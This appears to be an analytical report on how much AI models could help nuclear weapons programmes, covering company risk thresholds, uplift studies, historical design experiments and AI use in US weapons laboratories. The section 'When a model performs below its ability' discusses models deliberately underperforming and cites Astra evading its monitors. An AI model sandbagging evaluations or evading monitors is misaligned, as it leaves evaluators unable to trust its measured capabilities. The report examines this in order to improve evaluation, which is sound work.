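| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Part of CBRN, but the higher tiers describe biological and chemical threats | Novices in Tier 2, mainly experts in Tier 3 |
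| Anthropic, May 2025 | Part of a CBRN threshold | People or groups with basic training |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Part of a CBRN threshold | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Meta, February 2025 | Not covered | No one |

A combined threshold at least commits the company to act if it finds a nuclear danger. But a model will probably reach the threshold through biology, where the physical barriers are lower. Once the company has decided that a model may have crossed it for that reason, tests of the model's nuclear capabilities cannot change the decision, so the company has less reason to run them.

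The Anthropic and Google DeepMind thresholds also describe people with modest skills or resources. No company in the table sets a threshold for helping a state that has a large enrichment industry, though such a state could benefit much more than those people.

OpenAI opens the Astra system card with seven points that it considers most important for safety. The first is the model's "Critical" ability in cyberattacks, and none is about nuclear weapons. OpenAI tested Astra's refusals with a fixed set of prompts designed to get round them, covering biology, violence and cyberattacks. A nuclear set would be useful too, since the low rating OpenAI gave o1 in 2024 relied on refusals.

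### The European code of practice

The CBRN category in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers attacks and accidents, including help with designing, acquiring or using weapons and materials. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. They must therefore assess nuclear risk whether or not their own policies cover it in much detail. Meta, which leaves nuclear weapons out of its policy, refused to sign.

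The code has each company define its own risk tiers and does not require a separate tier for nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its public summary under the code. The framework's definition of CBRN risk closely follows the European wording and so includes nuclear weapons, but its higher tiers describe only biological and chemical weapons. European officials could ask OpenAI to add a nuclear tier.

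### Studying theft and sabotage instead of weapon design

The AI industry has also tried to study a part of the problem that experts can discuss more openly. In July and October 2025, the Frontier Model Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held online meetings between AI developers and nuclear security specialists. A half-day meeting and a panel discussion followed in December, according to the VCDNP.

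The organisers excluded weapon design because they could make little progress on it without extensive expertise and classified information. The Frontier Model Forum argues that studying the steps before weapon design avoids this difficulty. The meetings focused on theft of material usable in a nuclear device and on nuclear facility sabotage that severely harms people and the environment.

Participants identified three broad ways a model might help an attacker: combining scattered public information to find weaknesses, helping to plan an attack, and deceiving staff and disrupting systems with convincing false messages. Lackner and Kara report general agreement that AI would help most with choosing a target and planning. At the highest-risk sites, an attacker would probably still need to get in physically.

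The participants thought AI was more likely to make existing kinds of attack easier than to create new ones. The Forum calls AI a possible "accelerant". Nobody tested a model to reach this conclusion, and the Forum describes its findings as preliminary. Lackner and Kara present their paper as independent research, but Kara spoke on the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager.

Speeding up an old threat can still matter a great deal. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest. Suppose there are four layers and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each (these numbers are invented):

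chance of getting past all four = 0.1<sup>4</sup> = 1 in 10,000

If AI doubles an attacker's chance of getting past one layer, the overall chance of success doubles. If it doubles the chance at all four, the overall chance rises sixteenfold, to 16 in 10,000, without anyone inventing a new kind of attack. The smaller increase seems more realistic, because a model can help with information about a site but does nothing to a locked door or an armed guard. The size of the effect therefore depends on how many layers rely on attackers lacking information.

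The decision to study theft and sabotage makes sense when the concern is terrorism, because terrorists would have to steal or buy fissile material, and better security at storage sites would hinder them whichever AI model they used. This focus also let nuclear specialists and AI developers, who had previously had little contact, talk without revealing weapons secrets.

Theft is much less relevant to states. A government that enriches its own uranium does not need to break into a storage site. Its engineers would be more interested in help with enrichment, weaponisation, concealment or better warheads, none of which the workshops covered. The workshops also left out sites that hold radioactive sources but no nuclear material, though such sources could supply a dirty bomb.

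The Forum acknowledges that much of the important information about security procedures, weaknesses and threats is sensitive or classified, which makes it hard for AI companies to design realistic tests or set meaningful thresholds. It also found little knowledge in this area that is both specifically nuclear and harmful by itself, so a question set like Hecla's would not work well. It therefore suggests that testing and strengthening the protection of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing AI models.

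Testing with an invented facility might avoid some of these difficulties. Nuclear security trainers already use imaginary sites for exercises. Specialists could write documents for such a site with a known number of weaknesses, then compare how many a team finds using a model with how many a similar team finds using ordinary search tools. The company would need no secrets, and the comparison would measure uplift, which OpenAI's question sets could not do. The Forum wants to develop tests that need no sensitive information, but as of January 2026 it had not published one.

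## Why is uplift so hard to measure?

The most direct way to measure uplift would be an experiment comparing how far people get towards a nuclear weapon with an AI model and how far a similar group gets without one. Nobody can run that experiment. The right answers are secret, few people are qualified to mark participants' answers, most of the work would be illegal, and it is uncertain what people can do without AI. A model may also do worse in a test than it would for a real user. An American weapons laboratory ran roughly half of this experiment in the 1960s, using a group without AI, and biologists ran a complete one in their own field in 2025.

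### A secret answer key and few people to mark with it

Many of the right answers in weapon design are Restricted Data. People have the best chance of answering a question with a search engine when the answer is public, so a study built on such questions gives little evidence about the parts of the work that public sources don't cover.

Under US law, information on nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment someone creates it, even if that person used only public sources. Participants in a realistic study would therefore need clearances to read their own answers, and an AI company could not keep the transcripts on its ordinary computers.

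Even people with security clearances do not have a complete answer key. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) draws partly on interviews with American weapons designers, who use large computer simulations. In the version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), the designers say that the simulations are only approximations, and that a prediction was "pretty good" if a weapon's measured yield came within 25 percent of it. Lawrence Livermore's first two test devices failed in 1953, although its designers presumably expected them to work. A panel grading an unfamiliar design on paper could also wrongly conclude that it would work.

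Such a panel would also be hard to assemble. It takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article the CIA published in 2013. Even at the height of the Cold War, only about 50 people in the United States had reached that level. The country has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so few designers still at work have checked their own predictions against a test. They also maintain the arsenal, which limits the time they can spend grading a chatbot's answers.

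### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts called the spread of nuclear weapons the "Nth country problem", because they did not know how many countries would follow the first four. In the spring of 1964, before China's first test, Livermore began a secret experiment to find out how hard it would be for a newcomer to design a weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified records, has collected what the government has released about the experiment.

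Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had designed a weapon. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the stated aim was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The weapon had to be powerful enough to matter militarily and to give a small country more influence in its foreign relations.

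To keep secrets from reaching the team, the organisers let the physicists use open literature and unclassified computing help, but not classified information. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's visible reaction to a bad idea would have given them a clue. A modern study of AI would need a similar rule, since a human supervisor's hints could otherwise be mistaken for help from the model.

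Livermore had expected the experiment to take a year. The team finished its draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory staged an imaginary test of the design in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then briefed the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of a television news programme. They learned whether they had succeeded only after their last briefing at Livermore. According to Dobson, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly on the scale of Hiroshima. Officials described the experiment as a success.

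If Livermore was right, secrecy about design was already too weak by 1967 to stop a few very good physicists. This limits how much AI can raise a similar team's chance of producing a design. If the team had a 90% chance without AI, even a perfect model could add only ten percentage points, though it might also save the team a year or two. An evaluator who measured only success would miss the time saved, which would be most of the benefit.

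But the experiment is a poor baseline for almost anyone else. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore selected its staff strictly, and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and an appendix to their report discusses "possible security leak[s]" there and in the open literature. Government reviewers removed the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether any leaks helped.

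The experiment also had only one team, and a single success rules out only very low success rates, roughly those below 5 percent. Three years is also not a reliable estimate of how long the work takes. The physicists worked part-time and chose a harder approach over one they could have finished much sooner, partly because they found it more appealing. Two Livermore critics, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. The Nuclear Museum notes that some experts doubt the team's confidence in its success, but censors have removed so much of Eby and Germain's critique that its other objections are unclear.

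Most importantly, the team produced only a design on paper and did not obtain any material or build anything. The report estimated that facilities to make the plutonium would cost about $60 million in the prices of the time, plus $10 million a year to run. They would need a staff of several hundred, compared with the two or three people who produced the design.

Sixty years of publications and the internet have since made the open literature much larger and easier to search. A modern team without AI would probably need less time than Dobson and Selden, but nobody has published a repeat of the experiment that measured how much less.

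### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as written knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People usually learn it by working beside someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if all the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them back would have to reinvent much of the work.

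Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical engineering. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that technological skill had proved just as important as knowledge of nuclear physics.

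They also compare later programmes, some of which began with a great deal of information about the American bomb. The dates below are MacKenzie's, and some are approximate:

| Programme | Start and first test | Time | Knowledge from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | 3 years | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | 4 years | A detailed diagram and description from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
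| Britain | 1947–1952 | 5 years | More than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955–1960 | 5 years | Scientists who had worked on material production, but not weapon design |
| China | 1955–1964 | 9 years | Some Soviet help, but no designer with experience of a successful programme |

None of the later programmes was faster than the first, even though their scientists knew that a bomb was possible and two of them set out to copy the American design. This suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge slowed them, but they also needed years to build an industry for producing fissile material, and the British had to compete with other parts of their own government for skilled staff. Pakistan's case is clearer evidence of the role of tacit knowledge. According to US officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, and Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master an important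 part of it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge some counter-evidence. The first tests by other countries all seem to have succeeded, and the Soviet Union, France and China built their weapons without much personal contact with experienced designers. Dennis concludes more cautiously that a lack of tacit knowledge is unlikely to stop a programme, but makes it slower, more expensive and more prone to early failure. The Nth Country Experiment fits this view. Its physicists already had practical skill in physics and never had to find out what went wrong when someone tried to make the parts.

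The historical baseline for a whole programme is also uncertain. The five times in the table range from three to nine years, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 years. If AI helped the next country build a bomb six months sooner, nobody could detect the difference by comparing its total time with these.

Interactive AI could partly weaken the argument from tacit knowledge. Some knowledge is tacit only because nobody has bothered to write it down, or because it is scattered across manuals and forum posts where a learner would not think to look. Unlike a textbook, a model can answer questions about the learner's own failed experiment, prompt for a photograph and suggest what to check next, as an experienced colleague would. Dennis also points out that skills can stop being tacit. Copying DNA in a laboratory once depended on a technician with "golden hands", but now people buy a machine to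 do it.

But a model learns mainly from what people have recorded. Weapons laboratories do not publish their failures, so a model would have few examples of what a particular failure looks like. The model also depends on the user to notice and describe the important detail, and beginners often lack that skill. Weapons designers still rely on personal judgement after decades of working with simulations checked against real explosions. A general-purpose model without those test results is unlikely to replace that judgement. AI tutoring probably weakens the argument most for ordinary skills in machining, electronics and chemistry, which many people have written about, and least for skills found only in weapons laboratories.

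### A trial in a biology laboratory

Biologists have tested for uplift by having people do practical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked without instruction on five tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that is a common laboratory tool. The AI companies' safety classifiers were switched off, so the models were less likely to refuse.

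The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Chance could easily explain the difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

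Other results were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, which takes considerable manual skill, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect looks modest for beginners using 2025 models, but the trial does not establish that there was none.

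The trial was too small because the work was harder than its designers expected. They had assumed that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. With success as rare as it was, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. If only one person in a thousand succeeded without AI, it would need about 23,500 in each group.

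The participants may also have got less out of the models than skilled users would. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Those who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst case. Models have also improved greatly since the summer of 2025.

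Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which suggests that videos can pass on some skills that people think of as tacit. There are no public instructional videos from inside warhead factories, so videos are a much weaker substitute for a mentor in weaponisation than in biology, and models also have much weaker material to learn from.

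### Why there is no nuclear version

Hong and colleagues could replace a dangerous virus with a much safer one and still have people do most of the same work. There is no similar substitute for a complete nuclear weapon. US law forbids private citizens to make one, and a government that let amateur volunteers try would have to give them weapons-usable material. A harmless imitation could test whether they can machine a part, but not whether the finished device would work.

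Marking would be much harder too. In the biology trial, instruments counted living cells, and an outside company read the DNA that participants had assembled. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. For a weapon design, the instrument would be a panel of cleared experts. Suppose 640 people each handed in a design, two experts marked each one, and each marking took three days. Ten experts would need 384 working days apiece, well over a year. (The marking times are invented.)

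A nuclear programme also takes years and needs a large organisation. Even a rerun of the Nth Country Experiment, with some teams using AI, could take longer than the useful life of the models. The participants would leave with dangerous new knowledge. A government could accept this risk for a few cleared physicists, as Livermore did, but hardly for hundreds of volunteers.

Several partial substitutes are more practical. For example, evaluators could give engineers a harmless project in a related trade, such as repairing an unfamiliar precision machine, and compare those with AI to those without it. The project could include real materials, mistakes and deadlines. But models are trained on plenty of public text about ordinary engineering, so they may help more there than in weapons work.

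Cleared staff at a weapons laboratory could do short parts of a design problem with and without a model. This would bring in the secret knowledge, but laboratory staff are far more skilled than most adversaries and would have to pretend not to know things they had known for years. New recruits would be better, which is why Livermore used them. Evaluators could also record how far each person gets, as the biology trial did, because this produces useful data even when hardly anyone finishes.

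The remaining option is to ask experts. Bajema and Zarka chose structured expert elicitation, a planned series of interviews, surveys and workshops, because there were few historical cases or good datasets on AI in weapons programmes. The method can cover secret programmes and events that have never happened, but the biology trial is a reason for caution. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which meant they expected AI to more than double the success rate. They overestimated both groups. The trial exposed that error, but nuclear experts could be wrong by as much in either direction without anyone finding out.

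### When a model performs below its ability

An uplift study can measure only the help a model actually gives. The model may refuse, give a vague answer out of caution, or deliberately do badly, as Astra could when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors.

Suppose a model's full help would raise a group's success rate from 20 to 40 percent, but the model withholds that help from half of the participants who use it. About 30 percent of the group would then succeed, and the evaluators would report an uplift of 10 percentage points instead of 20. Recruiting more participants would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

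Evaluators can check whether a model is holding back by giving it harmless problems that need the same skills as the weapons problems. If it does well on the harmless problems and badly on the weapons problems, it may be holding back. In most fields that gap would be fairly strong evidence, but here it could also arise because the model has read much less about nuclear weapons than about ordinary engineering. This is partly why it is hard to answer Khlaaf's objection that a careless test and a careful one could both find nothing.

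Further training on correct answers can sometimes bring out an ability that a model has hidden. For weapons problems, the correct answers are classified, so only a government laboratory could do this fully. The laboratory would also have to check that the training had not simply taught the model the answers.

### Two calculations, two verdicts

Here are two simple models, with invented numbers, that reach different verdicts on the same help with design work.

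The first is a schedule like the one for Iran, with material production and design in parallel. A state needs six years for the material, three for the design and a final year for assembly, so it has a weapon after seven years. If AI halves the design time, the total does not change:

time to a weapon = max(6, 1.5) + 1 = 7 years

The second model concerns a group that may never succeed. It has a 0.001 chance of obtaining the material and a 0.3 chance of producing a workable design. If it manages both, assume for simplicity that it can assemble the weapon:

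chance of a weapon = 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

Now AI raises the chance of a workable design to 0.6:

chance of a weapon = 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006

AI has doubled the group's chance of success, but that chance is still below one in a thousand. Even a perfect design could not raise it above that, because the group would still need the nuclear material. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that better protection of nuclear material may be worth more than tests of AI models. A small probability can still matter. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the extra 0.0003 amounts to 30 expected deaths for each group that tries.

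The conclusions differ because the models estimate different things. The schedule suits a determined state with the money to finish. It assumes success and estimates when it will come, so only the slowest of the parallel tasks affects the date. The chain of probabilities suits a group that will probably fail. It estimates the chance of success, and because every step has to work, doubling the chance at any one of them doubles the overall chance.

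The schedule also leaves out a benefit of faster design, because it assumes that the first design works. Suppose instead that each three-year attempt has a 30 percent chance of producing a workable design, and that attempts are independent. The state has time for two attempts before its material is ready:

chance of a workable design = 1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup> = 51 percent

If AI halves the time for each attempt, the state can fit in four:

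chance of a workable design = 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 76 percent

The earliest possible date for a weapon has not changed, but the state is now much more likely to meet it. This assumes that the designers can tell when an attempt has failed, which may be difficult without a nuclear test. Evaluators should therefore record both how much time a model saves and how often the finished work is right, since a study that measured only one could miss most of the effect.

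## How much could AI help a state that already has a weapons programme?

AI could probably save an established weapons programme a lot of engineering time and paperwork, but there is no reliable public figure for how much. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the United States. The NNSA (2026) says it developed an experimental flight test vehicle seven times faster by using AI, supercomputers and 3D printing, but it published no method for calculating that figure. The Department of Energy hopes to cut the development of weapon components from years to months. Applying either figure to China, Russia or North Korea takes a good deal of guesswork.

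### What a public chatbot lacks

Testing a public chatbot on weapons questions shows what it learned in training, but a weapons laboratory can use the same model with simulation codes, records of past nuclear tests, a supercomputer, and engineers who notice its mistakes.

Nuclear Engineering International describes a demonstration at Lawrence Livermore in which researchers took an open-source language model and trained it further on internal documentation for one of the laboratory's simulation codes. A human designer then gave the model a hand-drawn diagram and a request in ordinary English. The model set up the simulation, ran thousands of variations and produced a new design. The design was for a target used in fusion experiments, not a weapon, though the NNSA paid for the work. A tester who only put questions to the original model would have learned little about what it could do with the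 laboratory's code.

A chatbot test can also overstate how much AI would help, because a correct answer to a hard question about reactor physics adds nothing for a state whose physicists already know the answer.

Such a state could also do more without the AI system being assessed, because its laboratories may have used specialised AI for years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory formed its Vidya project in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released, to bring together machine-learning research meant to make design work more efficient and support decisions about the stockpile.

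### Where AI could save time

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. It aims to connect the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, their supercomputers and their data with AI, and to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, according to POWER's *DOE Details 26 Genesis Mission AI Challenges*. A week after the launch, the NNSA (2025) asked companies and universities for ideas, and listed faster nuclear weapons development among its aims. The Department of Energy has since published two lists of goals, which give a fair idea of where its experts expect AI to help.

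AI could most obviously help with simulation, where surrogate models can approximate slow simulations much faster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, cites a weather model that reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. But weather forecasters have decades of daily observations to train and check such a model, whereas weapons designers have far fewer measurements. The physics can also be too complicated for the available computers. In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Breaking the ICE*, researchers said their automated design method for fusion experiments worked with one-dimensional simulations, and they hoped El Capitan, the laboratory's newest supercomputer, would let them extend it to two and three dimensions.

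Even an enormous speed-up in simulation may shorten the whole project only slightly. Generous and his colleagues say that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Suppose simulation accounts for two of those ten years (an invented share) and AI makes it 45,000 times faster:

new total = 8 years + (2 years / 45,000) ≈ 8 years

The project is 20 percent shorter. To finish in one year, the laboratory would also have to speed up nearly everything else, including manufacturing, testing and certification. Designers might instead use the extra speed to examine more options, which would improve the weapon without delivering it sooner.

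The department also wants to speed up those other steps. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, the later of the two lists, describes a system that would screen materials by simulation, direct robotic laboratories to test them, and learn from the results. The system is meant to cut months of development to days. In the same document, the department promises to cut the time for weapon components and systems "from years to months" by automating much of the work of setting up simulations, planning tests and sorting the results.

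In manufacturing, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *AI at LLNL* describes a working system that photographs each layer of a 3D-printed part and uses AI to measure the part as it is printed. Its developers demonstrated it on a part too large for a conventional CT scan. This kind of inspection saves labour and catches faulty parts early, but the laboratory does not say how much time it saves.

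Some of the largest time savings may come from using AI for office work. The Department of Energy's February 2026 list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, sets a target of cutting planning and documentation time at hazardous nuclear sites by more than half. It also proposes digitising eight decades of weapons records so that designers can compare new simulations with old test results. Public chatbots have not been trained on those records, and a younger weapons programme would have fewer records of its own to digitise.

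All these figures are targets, and the spending so far looks exploratory. The NNSA gave Amazon Web Services $10 million for a pilot to "rapidly validate core AI concepts", according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. The article also quotes John Wagner, director of Idaho National Laboratory, as saying on Amazon's own blog that AI had demonstrated capabilities that "will lead to" design cycles of months instead of years. That is a prediction, and Wagner's laboratory works mainly on reactors.

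### What Aires Tide demonstrates

Aires Tide is the first finished product of the Genesis Mission, and Williams presents it as a model for future weapons work. It is a flight test vehicle, an 11-foot metal cone that carries instruments but no nuclear explosive.

According to Williams in War on the Rocks, engineers gave the AI model the requirements and it produced thousands of design options. Simulations on El Capitan narrowed these down, the engineers and the model refined the remaining designs over several rounds, and people made the final choice. Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia National Laboratories, said in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* that his team had connected the AI to its existing simulation tools. The AI could then run the tools itself, compare the results and offer the engineers a choice, which spared them most of the work of setting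 up each simulation.

The claims about savings all come from the NNSA and its laboratories, and they are slightly inconsistent. *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (Sandia Lab News, 2026) gives the clearest account of the schedule.

| Source | Time | Cost | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | 7 times faster | 15 times cheaper | "Traditional manufacturing" |
| Sandia Lab News | 5 months instead of about 2 years | 15 times cheaper | The usual process |
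| Williams, in War on the Rocks | No figure | Perhaps 10 times cheaper per flight test | Test vehicles costing $1–2 million each |
| Turner, in SIGNAL Media | "Substantially faster" | "Less expensive" | The laboratory's own unpublished data |

Five months instead of 24 is 4.8 times faster, not seven, though the NNSA may have been counting a different part of the work. Sandia's five months ran from October 2025 to March 2026, but the flight tests took place in May, about seven months after the work began. If the usual two years includes a flight test, the project was only three to four times faster. None of the four accounts mentions an outside check of the savings.

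A larger difficulty is that the project combined AI with 3D printing. Sandia printed the whole body in less than a week, in seven nested pieces, and Turner said that standard manufacturing "would take us forever". Measuring the uplift from AI requires knowing how long the same engineers would have taken with the same printer but no AI. To take an invented figure, if they would have taken ten months, AI would account for five of the 19 months saved and the printer for the other 14. The laboratories could find out by giving two similar teams the same specification and printer, but giving only one team the AI. This would be fairly cheap, and they could probably publish the result because the vehicle is not a weapon.

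It is also unclear what the cost figures include. An industry team spent most of a year at Los Alamos installing its AI model on Venado, another of the supercomputers used for the design. If the NNSA left this out, Aires Tide cost more than the figures show, though later projects will not have to pay for the installation again.

The team dropped smaller versions of the vehicle, at least one of them half-size, from a balloon at 32,000 feet. Those conditions were much milder than the ones faced by a warhead on a long-range missile, which falls from space at many times the speed of sound. Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator that it does not intend to produce, so the five months did not include showing that a factory could make it reliably for decades.

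I find it credible that AI saved the team a useful amount of time. Engineers do a lot of the kind of work Turner describes, and a model that can operate simulation software is well suited to it. But the project is weak evidence that AI could speed up work on a whole warhead as much, and no evidence that a model could replace the laboratories' codes or experts.

### The Los Alamos argument

Generous, Cook and Pruet make the bolder claim that AI undermines the assumptions behind American defence planning. They argue that planners rely on the pace of American weapons construction staying in step with the pace of science, which determines what an adversary might invent to defeat those weapons. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy expects to use these submarines until late in the century. If AI speeds up science but not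 construction, an adversary could find a way to defeat such a system before it enters service or soon afterwards.

They support this with examples of fields where AI produced results much earlier than past trends suggested. Besides weather modelling, they cite protein structure prediction, where matching AI's results at the old rate would have taken until the 2070s. In materials science, AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the previous rate. These are real advances, but researchers in these fields had large public datasets for training AI. Most of the compounds are also only computer predictions, and someone still has to make each one and find a use for it.

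The most interesting part of the paper concerns the price of failure. Generous and his colleagues imagine six mathematicians looking for a new way to break codes. A year of their work might cost about $1 million and produce one promising idea. An AI system might generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. The comparison depends on:

cost per success = cost per attempt / chance of success per attempt

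At $300 for a thousand attempts, each AI attempt costs 30 cents. It could then be about three million times less likely to succeed than the human team's attempt and still be equally good value.

This works for codes because a computer can check an answer at almost no cost. Checking costs much more in most weapons work. If checking each idea took $10,000 of computing and expert time, an AI attempt would have to be at least a hundredth as likely to succeed as the human one. The check may also be wrong. Suppose an AI produces 10,000 designs, only one of which works, and one in every hundred of the others passes the simulation by mistake. The engineers would have about 101 designs that passed and no easy way to tell which one works. For the nuclear parts of a weapon, finding out might take a test explosion, which other countries would probably detect. A state can therefore expect large numbers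 of cheap AI attempts to help more in subjects such as software and mathematics than in warhead design.

Generous and colleagues propose several changes at the weapons laboratories:

- an "AI Factory for Defense Science", with enough computing power to run AI agents in large numbers, both to look for threats and to develop defences
- new ways of working built around AI, which many staff would have to learn
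- a separate organisation inside the laboratories, protected from their usual procedures, to try these out quickly
- clearer warnings to the rest of the government about how AI may change threats

They also want closer partnerships with AI companies. When they wrote in November 2025, they thought the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for important defence work. The Genesis Mission, launched two weeks later, has since taken up much of this agenda.

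They argue that the United States has to try the factory because nobody can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would discover. Trying it would certainly be more informative than questioning a chatbot. But the three work at or with a laboratory that would benefit from the investment, and the Los Alamos office for AI in national security, where Generous works, helped pay for the paper. They acknowledge that they know of no breakthrough produced by AI so far that could undermine American military superiority.

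Shaw and colleagues regard nuclear weapons and delivery systems as "relatively insulated" from technological change. They expect more disruption from surrounding technologies, such as commercial sensors and data that could expose a nuclear force and the people who run it. If they are right, an adversary with an established arsenal might gain more by using AI to find weaknesses in American forces than by using it to design a better warhead. Like the Los Alamos paper, Shaw and colleagues want modernisation to do more than replace Cold War systems.

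### Would China, Russia or North Korea gain as much?

The AI model is the easiest part for another country to copy. The Livermore demonstration used an open-source model, and Generous and his colleagues note that such models are not far behind the best commercial ones. SIGNAL Media reports that Aires Tide used "OpenAI Version 3", presumably o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Openly available models have probably caught up with o3 since then. A foreign laboratory could run such a model on its own isolated computers, where no AI company could notice or refuse its requests.

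Test data is much harder to copy. The United States carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, the Soviet Union about 700, China about 45 and North Korea six. Six tests would be very little data for training a surrogate model, however good the software, though North Korea could add results from non-nuclear experiments. Russia inherited the extensive Soviet test record and experienced designers, but its AI industry is weaker and sanctions make it harder to buy advanced chips. China has less test data but strong AI companies and a huge manufacturing industry.

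Which state gains most depends on whether AI mainly replaces scarce experts or mainly makes existing data and computers more useful. Williams argues that AI and 3D printing get round a shortage of engineering talent, and calls a machine the vehicle's "principal designer". If he is right, North Korea could benefit more than the United States, relative to its size. Turner's account suggests that AI mainly adds to existing resources, because the AI was useful largely through simulation tools that the laboratories already had. I think AI is more likely to replace experts in ordinary engineering and software, and to make existing data and computers more useful in warhead physics.

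Some American savings would not carry over at all. A state that never required much safety paperwork cannot save time by automating it.

Public claims about what these countries are doing go well beyond the evidence offered for them. The Department of Energy justifies speeding up weapons design by pointing to adversaries' "clear intent" to speed up theirs, but it cites no intelligence and does not say that they are using AI to do it. Generous and his colleagues call it a "reasonable guess" that adversaries are already using AI agents, or soon will be, to generate and assess tens of thousands of possible military breakthroughs a week. They also say that China has closely integrated its AI companies with its armed forces, but the study they cite is about the military's use of civilian AI in general, which is not evidence about China's warhead laboratories. Williams says the United States is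 in a "capabilities race" with Russia and China, but gives no example of either using AI for nuclear design. None of these sources cites an intelligence finding that a foreign weapons laboratory has saved time with AI, though American agencies would have good reason to keep such a finding secret.

### Comparing the two sides

The NNSA has a broader method for questions like this, called "net assessment", which compares the strengths, weaknesses and trends of two competitors. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then NNSA administrator, had the three weapons laboratories develop a capacity for it. The approach comes from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, founded in 1973, which the strategist Andrew Marshall led for about 40 years. *Assessing the nuclear inflection point* (Gibson, 2024) describes how each laboratory has its own team and the three teams then agree on joint reports. The Los Alamos team,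 which includes weapons scientists, intelligence analysts, data analysts and policy experts, does research and holds workshops, and planned to add wargames.

A test of a model measures what one product can do on a set of tasks. A net assessment would combine that result with what each country's laboratories already have, how quickly they adopt new tools, and what their leaders want. Gibson does not mention AI, but Hruby had said that the deterrence work would examine "disruptive technologies".

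The two methods can give quite different impressions of the same technology. Suppose a new warhead takes the United States ten years and a rival eight. AI then saves the Americans 40 percent of their time and the rival 20 percent:

United States: 10 × 0.6 = 6 years

rival: 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 years

A tester who looked only at the rival would report that AI had brought its next warhead 19 months closer. A net assessment would also report that the rival had lost its two-year lead. (All these numbers are invented, and real ones would come with wide ranges.)

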